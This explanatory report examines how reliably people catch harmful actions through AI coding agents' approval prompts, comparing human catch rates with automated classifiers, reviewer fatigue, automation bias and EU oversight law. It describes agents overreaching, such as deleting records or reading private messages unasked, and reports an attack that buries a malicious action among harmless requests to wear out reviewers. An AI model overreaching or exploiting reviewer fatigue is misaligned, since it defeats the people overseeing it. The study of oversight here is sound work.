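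| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Calling the airport is hardly harmful, and many users would be glad of it. Excluding that action, the group that had to approve every action caught 68% of overreach. But about a third of them let the assistant permanently delete a work record or read their private messages, neither of which they had asked for.

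The percentages in the last column leave out people whose rules had already decided whether the action could go ahead. People who felt strongly about their private messages could choose "never" and avoid the prompt, so those who still saw it may already have been more permissive. That difference can't explain the group's lower overall protection, because Yan counted the actions that "never" rules blocked.

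People's earlier answers poorly predicted what they approved. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how an assistant should handle similar actions. In the group with rules, people who had answered "never" later approved 24 of 56 matching actions when the assistant asked. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, since the later prompt gave details that the earlier question lacked. Participants in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least, reported feeling in control.

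### Why the catch rates differ

The number of prompts explains little of the difference. Yan's participants saw at most 18, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50. But even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of harmful actions, compared with 60% in Yan's study. Fatigue may have lowered their average by a few points, which still leaves a gap of more than 40 points.

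How visible the harm is probably matters more. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, such as "Read your private messages", but a coding prompt often shows a command, and the user has to work out what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and this problem contributed to 31 of them. The paper gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

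*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing people more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the reviewer can't spot the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

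The researchers split 80 volunteers between four versions of the approval prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. People approved 24.2% when the prompt arranged the same information to show the consequence of the action, though the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance.

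People took longer to decide when they had better information, with a median of 16 seconds for the short description and 39 seconds for the full log. They also approved slightly fewer safe requests, 85.8% when the consequence was spelled out compared with 91.7% with the short description.

Visibility can't fully explain the difference, however. Even with the least informative prompt, Hossain and colleagues found a catch rate of 45%, more than three times that of Anthropic's testers. Anthropic also describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, although the danger may be clearer to a security engineer than to other people.

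A reviewer's skill affects how many faults they notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made an automatic check fail, but when faulty code passed the check, they found and fixed the problem in only 28 of 71 tasks. The rate was 17% among beginners, 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants were reviewing finished code and could take several minutes to test it, so these figures don't measure how often people would catch a harmful action at an approval prompt.

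It is unclear how skilled Anthropic's testers were. The company's article calls them "paid professional testers", while the caption of its chart calls them "paid developers", as quoted by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Testers with little command-line experience would probably miss more harmful actions. Yan's participants had no professional software background, but they didn't need one to understand that the assistant was trying to buy a lounge pass.

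People also had different jobs. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Before they began, they answered questions about unrequested purchases, public posts and reading private messages, the kinds of overreach they were about to see. Anthropic's testers had come for a coding study. The permission prompts interrupted their work, as they do for most real users of coding agents, who want to finish a piece of software.

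Harmful requests were also far more common in the studies with high catch rates. They made up 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day and half of the requests that Hossain and colleagues used. Someone who has just rejected one bad request has a reason to read the next one closely. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw a single planted command, sometimes after dozens of ordinary ones.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of this effect. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This difference suggests that the extra caution after a failure may wear off quickly, although the second figure comes from only six people.

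Different stakes are a less convincing explanation, because nobody in either experiment could lose anything real. Yan's participants had to imagine that the money and messages were their own, though, while Anthropic's testers worked on someone else's code.

No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't known how much each contributes to the gap. The most plausible explanation is that people catch far more harmful requests when supervision is their main task, requests are in plain language and harmful ones are frequent. Ordinary use of a coding agent usually meets none of these conditions, so the catch rate there is more likely to resemble Anthropic's result than Yan's, at least for prompts that show individual commands.

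### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 for severity meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

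Harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the paid testers, the real users had their own work at stake, but the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, mainly because it includes only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 12 contain serious harm, and all 12 are flagged. If the safety systems flag 200 manual sessions, 6% of those contain serious harm. If they flag 500 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions run longer and do more that looks unusual, the share is only 2.4%. Auto mode would then look more than twice as safe even though the amount of harm was the same. Flagging could also distort the result in the other direction, and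 Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates needed to check.

Users had also chosen their own mode. Someone working on a live database might keep manual approval because a mistake would do a lot of damage, while someone building a prototype might switch to auto mode. The manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both methods caught the same share of attempts. Random assignment would have prevented this. The experiment with paid testers avoids the problem because Anthropic compared people and the classifier on the same commands.

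Using a model as the grader may also bias the results, because the classifier is a language model too and both may fail to detect the same kinds of harm. The grader would then miss some of the harm that the classifier let through, making auto mode look safer than it was. Having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode was used would help rule this out.

Even without these problems, harm per session would not measure how often people catch harmful actions, because it also depends on how often the agent attempts them. The sessions also showed a smaller gap between people and the classifier than the experiment did. In the experiment, people let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%. If the agent had made equally many attempts in both modes and flagging had worked the same way, the manual sessions should have contained about eight times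 as much serious harm as the classifier sessions. They contained 2.6 times as much. Real users may catch more than the paid testers did, the classifier may miss more in real work, or the selection of sessions may have hidden part of the difference, but this comparison can't establish which.

### Objections to the 13.6% figure

The testers didn't own the code, so real users could well catch more than 13.6%. A developer who could lose a week of work has a much better reason to read a command than someone paid to take part in a study. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners reported watching an agent depended partly on how risky the task felt.

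But time, fatigue and trust in the agent also affected the same practitioners, and all three can make an owner careless. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first half of their reviews to the second, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The agents' code may have improved over the same period, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers missed more, but it suggests that people reviewing real work don't always keep scrutinizing it as closely. Yan's participants caught most overreach even though they had nothing real at stake, so a lack of ownership doesn't by itself produce a catch rate as low as 13.6%.

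The testers also knew that they were being evaluated, which could have made them more or less careful. People often take more care when they know someone is watching, in which case ordinary users would catch even less. But the testers might also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage, and approved commands they would have questioned on their own computers. Anthropic tried to limit the effect by not telling them which behaviour it was measuring, so they probably weren't looking out for dangerous commands, but they could still have assumed that the test was safe.

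Because each tester saw only one planted command, the study can't show how catch rates vary between people. One tester in seven might read every prompt, or everyone might read about one prompt in seven. If some people are consistently careful, a company could reduce harm by finding them and giving them the riskiest approvals. If everyone reads only some prompts, it would have to change the prompts or the way people work. Researchers could distinguish these cases by planting several commands per person, but testers who noticed one might start looking for others.

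A planted command may also be easier or harder to catch than a real one. It can be easier because it has nothing to do with the task. Anthropic reports that in real use, dangerous actions often look like reasonable attempts to solve the user's problem but go beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent asked to clean up old branches of a project might delete the shared copies as well as the local ones. A reviewer who misses a clearly dangerous command will probably miss many of these too, so in this respect the experiment may overstate how often people catch harmful actions.

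Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that performed better in it. It benefits if users accept auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without interruption. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected safe commands during the study. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the harmful ones.

There are still some reasons to take the result seriously. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and the gap of 800 commands to 6 is too large for small design errors to explain. Anthropic had also published less flattering results for an earlier version of the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions at the company. With so few actions, the true miss rate could have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000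 ordinary actions by employees' agents, so it did not catch dangerous actions by blocking everything.

Outside evidence supports the general finding more than the exact number. Studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues both found that people approved a large share of the actions they should have stopped, even under conditions that favoured the reviewer. Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but points out that the classifier still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Nobody has independently repeated Anthropic's experiment yet.

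The 89% also comes from one classifier and one set of commands. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers on tasks in which an agent was about to damage files. One approver blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks, but four others blocked it in only 0% to 15%. Replacing a person with an automated check therefore doesn't guarantee that more harmful commands will be caught.

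### How much harm gets through

Suppose an autonomous test finds that an agent attempts something harmful in 2% of tasks, and people then use it for 10,000 tasks. The agent makes 200 harmful attempts. If every attempt reaches a reviewer and the agent behaves as it did in the test, the harm that gets through depends only on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Harmful actions that get through | How far the test overstates harm |
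|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 190 | 1.05 times |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | 173 | 1.16 times |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers early in a session | 166 | 1.2 times |
| 60% | Yan's participants who approved every action | 80 | 2.5 times |
| 89% | Anthropic's classifier | 22 | 9.1 times |

If reviewers stop harmful actions at the overall rate for Anthropic's testers, the autonomous test overstates the harm by 16%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in such a test. Keeping sessions short would help only a little, because a reviewer who always performed at the early-session rate would still let 166 harmful actions through. At the rate from Yan's study, the test would overstate the harm by a factor of 2.5, which is enough to change a decision about whether to use the agent.

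None of these catch rates makes a long run of tasks safe. Over 100 tasks, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is about 83% if people catch 13.6% of harmful actions, 55% if they catch 60%, and 20% if they catch 89%.

The 60% rate would also be hard to sustain when only 2% of tasks involve a harmful attempt. The participants who achieved it also refused about 6% of the actions their tasks required. A reviewer who did the same here, with one request per task, would stop 120 harmful actions but also refuse about 580 harmless ones. Five out of six refusals would be mistakes, and a person who kept blocking their own work for no reason would probably start to approve more. Anthropic's classifier would stop 178 harmful actions and, at the earlier version's 0.4% false-block rate, wrongly block about 40 harmless ones.

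Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its experiment measured how people respond to routine prompts while doing other work, so the 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how much an expert would catch in that kind of review.

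## Why approval turns into rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it. Tiredness probably explains only part of it, since Anthropic's testers blocked just 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later on. Research on pilots, doctors and web users points to several other causes, which need different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer, but not one who can't understand the request or has no time to read it.

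### When nearly every request is safe

Approving without reading can be a reasonable choice. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and would cause $5,000 of damage, and careful readers stop 60% of harmful requests. Reading a request then prevents 30 cents of damage on average. If reading takes an extra 20 seconds and the reader's time costs $90 an hour, it costs 50 cents per request, more than the damage it prevents.

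Reading becomes worthwhile if a harmful request would cause $100,000 of damage, because it then prevents $6 of damage on average for the same 50 cents. Users rarely know how much damage a request could cause. They may also not bear the loss themselves. An employee who skips the reading saves their own time, but a customer may lose the data.

Experience corrects the mistake slowly. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, someone who carefully reads 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. They could easily conclude that reading is pointless, even if the next harmful request would wipe a company's database.

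People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, because they gave up searching sooner. Reading a command is a different task from searching an image, but the result is a reason to distrust catch rates from experiments where a large share of the requests are harmful, such as those by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues.

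The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a related argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She cited vigilance studies that found even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People therefore can't watch for rare faults well, and engineers have to give that job to an automatic alarm. Someone then has to notice when the alarm itself fails, which happens even less often. The same problem arises when a company replaces human approval with an AI classifier and asks people to watch the classifier.

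### Repeated prompts

People respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, even if they aren't tired, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that 33.6% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

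Web browsers provide the largest body of evidence on repeated warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used data that Chrome and Firefox had collected on more than 25 million warnings shown to real users. Users clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. Many security experts had believed that nearly everyone ignored such warnings.

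Users were less cautious when the browser could not verify a website's identity. They clicked through a third of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Many of these warnings come from harmless mistakes in a site's setup, so users often have good reason to ignore them. Firefox could also save a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on repeat visits, which gave Chrome users more practice at dismissing warnings about sites they already trusted.

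Google later redesigned Chrome's warning, adding a prominent button that took users back to safety and putting the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) reported in *Improving SSL Warnings* that the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. They also found that most people still did not understand the threat, so the redesign worked by making the safe choice easy.

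Doctors face a similar problem when software warns them that a prescription may be unsafe. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Not all of these overrides were mistakes, since an alert may concern a drug combination that the patient has taken safely for years or a risk that the doctor has already considered. But a doctor who correctly dismisses dozens of such alerts can easily dismiss an important one too.

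Sorting alerts by severity seems to help. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One showed every alert the same way, while the other used a different kind of alert for each level of severity. Clinicians accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the hospital that sorted them, compared with 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the software at the first hospital didn't let clinicians continue with those orders. Nobody assigned the two systems at random, so the hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

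Blocking an action can also cause harm. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians changed their order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

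The warnings that worked were mostly rare or usually right, and the safe choice was clear. Approval prompts for coding agents usually have none of these advantages. They appear often, nearly all concern harmless actions, and saying no interrupts the user's work. A company could make its prompts more like the effective warnings by asking only about hard-to-reverse actions, if it can identify them reliably.

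### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of experiments on it and distinguished two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine didn't flag, and an error of commission by following the machine's wrong advice. An engineer who approves a harmful command because the agent recommended it makes an error of commission.

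An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) shows how attention contributes. Participants in a simple flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any engine problems that the system missed. They caught 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, but 82% when its reliability kept changing, presumably because they never learned to rely on it. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the system caught nearly all the failures. This fits the high catch rate among Yan's participants, who also only had to supervise.

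A better agent may therefore get less scrutiny. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research by Mosier and Skitka that people trust accurate systems more, and that the more they trust a system, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8% of practitioners said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Watching less closely is sensible if the agent's failures have become rarer and no more serious. But if the share of failures the user catches falls far enough, that drop can cancel the agent's improvement.

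Whether people correct an AI system depends on effort as well as trust. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Approval prompts also make rejecting more work than accepting. Approving takes one click, but a user who rejects a command may have to explain the problem, wait for a new plan and read it.

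Anchoring can add to the bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. They also cite interviews with experienced developers who trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the mistake, which is when a reviewer is most needed.

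### Prompts that hide the effect, and deadlines

Even an attentive reviewer can't judge an action whose effect is invisible, as with the setup script described earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports that give some idea of how prompts that hide an action's effect, and people's own choices, contribute to damaged files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 came from GitHub issue pages. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused known harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

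Problems with user review played a part in 105 reports, or 36%. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, for example by turning on a setting called "YOLO mode". Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 reports. These counts total 111, so at least six reports involved both problems. Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and the model's own mistakes to 168, with some reports involving both.

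In the 80 reports, the agent never showed users a dangerous prompt that they could have overlooked. But frequent prompts may have led users to turn approval off, and the researchers argue that many do so to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Users can also turn off security measures that block legitimate work. In one report, a user disabled a protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

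The 105 reports show how approval can fail, but not how often it does. People tend to report the damage they suffered, not the harmful commands they rejected, and nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from.

The researchers' remedy, a system called YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes to files until the user accepts them, so the user reviews what happened instead of what might happen. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as with the usual controls and needed fewer responses from the user. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage itself. In the other three, the damage remained in the list of changes for the user to reject. Seeing the actual changes makes the decision easier to understand, though a user in a hurry could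 still accept the whole list.

Many users are in a hurry. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described having three hours to deliver a piece of software and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". Another objected that an agent saves little time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information.

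People probably overstate how carefully they review requests. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. But only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, so these percentages may not hold for software developers in general.

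Still, people who review ordinary requests carelessly may review others with more care. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain greater privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This could be an efficient use of limited attention when the danger is visible in the request, but it offers little protection against a harmful command that looks routine.

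### Skills that fade

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation leaves operators with little practice at ordinary work, even though they must still handle emergencies, which require more skill than usual. This happens because engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge also noted that companies often install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask that same operator to check that it is working properly.

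Bainbridge wrote from experience with industrial processes and did not measure how fast skills fade. Bengio and colleagues cite more recent evidence from a clinical study of doctors who had used AI to help detect tumours.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was not randomized, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the decline.

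Programmers who stop writing code may similarly lose the ability to review it. Mitchell and colleagues add that beginners who rely on agents from the start may never acquire the skill. Experts are also vulnerable when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Better prompts and shorter sessions won't solve this, because the reviewer doesn't know what a mistake looks like.

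### When more requests make things worse

A company worried about harmful actions might send more of an agent's actions to a person for approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled how this could backfire. It used a simulation, with a formula in place of the human reviewer, rather than a study of people.

In the model, an automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions below a chosen threshold and refers the rest to the reviewer. Turan used 125 coding actions and labelled 83 of them as dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should never run. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends only on how many requests have come before:

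reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, meaning how many requests they can handle before their attention starts to fall. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, to 80% at the 35th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

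Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. If the guard refers too few actions, it allows dangerous ones itself. If it refers too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. The safest setting lies in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
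|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula also shows when an extra request is worthwhile. Suppose the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 80% and three more dangerous requests will arrive while it is still falling. An extra request now lowers the chance of catching each of those three by two percentage points, a total loss of 0.06 expected catches. To make up for this, the extra request must have at least a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, since 0.075 × 0.8 = 0.06.

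In this model, more requests do harm only because the guard can partly tell dangerous actions from safe ones, so the extra requests are ones it had already rated as probably safe. If the guard chose actions at random, each extra request would be as likely to be dangerous as the earlier ones. Even a worn-out reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous ones, so referring more would always help.

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer whose capacity was 25. When the guard referred 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it referred only 26%, the attack began to succeed only at about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, the chance of success reached 80% at either referral rate. In a report on managing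 the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that Google DeepMind researchers expect real attacks designed to wear out reviewers.

The simulation's percentages should not be read as forecasts. Turan chose the rate at which attention falls instead of measuring it, and two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary use. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers with rest. Turan presents the general shape of the result as the finding and calls for a study that measures fatigue in real reviewers.

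If reviewers catch a smaller share of harmful actions when they get more approval requests, evaluators can't measure a reviewer's catch rate once and apply it to every agent. Two agents could attempt the same number of harmful actions in an autonomous test, but the one that asks for permission more often could do more damage under supervision.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act addresses some of these problems in its rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the text on human oversight. Companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

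- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. But when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must verify the identification separately before anyone acts on it. This rule has some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

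These obligations do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 for many systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The amended *Article 113* applies them from 2 December 2027 for these uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery that already fall under EU safety law. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, generally exempts systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

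Whether Article 14 covers an agent depends on what the agent is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants could count as high-risk, but one that helps a programmer build an ordinary website generally would not. Many of the approval prompts people now click through will therefore fall outside the rule even after it takes effect.

Awareness of automation bias may also do little by itself to reduce it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that training and instructions don't prevent the bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers might treat the Act's awareness requirement as a matter of displaying a notice. They argue that the law should require measures that make the bias less likely.

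They also see a mismatch in who bears the duty. The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the organisation using the system controls the overseer's workload, training and working conditions. A separate article requires that organisation to choose competent overseers, but does not extend the duty about automation bias to the organisation. However, overseers who distrust every output may reject correct ones.

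Enforcement would be difficult because a regulator often can't tell whether an overseer's decision was biased without knowing the right answer. Planted requests can help, since the tester knows which ones the overseer should reject. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar proposal, "reliance drills", in which organisations periodically test whether their employees depend too heavily on AI.

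## How much supervision deployed agents receive

Human reviewers can catch only the actions they see. Users can turn approval off, write rules that automatically approve classes of commands, or use a product that has an AI model review requests instead. If most harmful actions skip human review in one of these ways, supervised deployment is close to an autonomous test, however carefully people read the requests they see.

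### Auto-approval and interruptions

The most detailed account of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents. At the time, Claude Code required manual approval by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval and let the agent run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

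Heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start, so the difference may not mean that people relax as they gain experience. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February 2026 had averaged about five a day or more. Because each heavy user runs many more sessions than a casual user, their habits strongly affect how much supervision the agent gets overall.

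Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose steadily, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger tasks. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled in about a month.

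### Less supervision, or a different kind

Anthropic thinks many experienced users auto-approve more because they supervise differently, watching the agent work and interrupting when something goes wrong. On this view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they can reject a bad step when the agent asks for approval. Rising auto-approval could instead mean that experienced users supervise less.

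The interruption rate gives this view limited support. Anthropic reports that auto-approval and interruptions both rise with experience, but does not show that the same users do both. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

People interrupted agents mostly to get the job done. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons.

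Interruptions are also rare compared with the number of actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, so interrupting 9% of turns means interrupting less than once per 100 actions. An agent that takes ten actions in 45 seconds starts a new one every four or five seconds. A person watching it has time to notice that it has misunderstood the task, but probably not to stop a single command that deletes a database.

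The same analysis found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Making the planning decisions can keep an agent on the right task, but the agent can still choose a destructive way of doing it.

Agents provide some of the supervision by stopping to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its pauses were requests for approval or confirmation. Pausing helps when an agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong or acts to avoid being stopped.

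Supervision was less common on harder tasks. Anthropic used a Claude model to classify nearly a million tool calls from its API, each a single use of a tool, such as running a program. The model classified 73% of them as involving a person in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because the model sometimes counted a person as involved when none was, although some customers may also review the work later without Anthropic seeing it. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, a category that includes finding unknown software flaws. The tasks most like those in hacking evaluations were therefore among the least supervised.

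Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, which makes it more reasonable to monitor agents instead of approving each action. But the irreversible calls may cause much of the serious damage, and a person who steps in late can't undo them, so monitoring is a poor substitute for approving those calls in advance.

### Approval rates and rejected plans

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts by mid-2026, compared with the 93% it had reported earlier. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

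The contrast shows that people still exercise some judgment. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does. A user might reject a sound plan because they want to add a feature or prefer a different approach, and doing so before work starts wastes little effort. Commands often follow from a plan the user has already accepted. A careful user could therefore reject many plans and very few commands.

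Like the earlier 93% figure, the 97% doesn't show how many harmful commands people catch. An automated reviewer can approve nearly everything and still catch most harmful actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an optional feature called Auto-review, in which a second agent decides on requests that would otherwise go to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it approves around 99% of these requests and rejected 90.3% of synthetic test cases in which an agent overreached. Planted commands, such as those that Anthropic's 1,053 testers mostly approved, are better evidence of human inattention.

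Users of Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, approve requests at a similar rate. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) analyses one week of interactive sessions in the agent's command-line version. Kiro prompted users for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, and they approved 97.1% of those requests. Users therefore rejected about one tool call in 220, while 84% ran without a prompt. Many of the calls that ran without a prompt may have been harmless, but users' attention to prompts could not have stopped any harmful ones.

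### Sessions without prompts

Approval rates leave out people who have stopped the agent from asking for permission. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. For Kiro, the figure was 13.4%. These figures and the earlier auto-approval rates measure different things, so they don't show whether the practice became more common during 2026.

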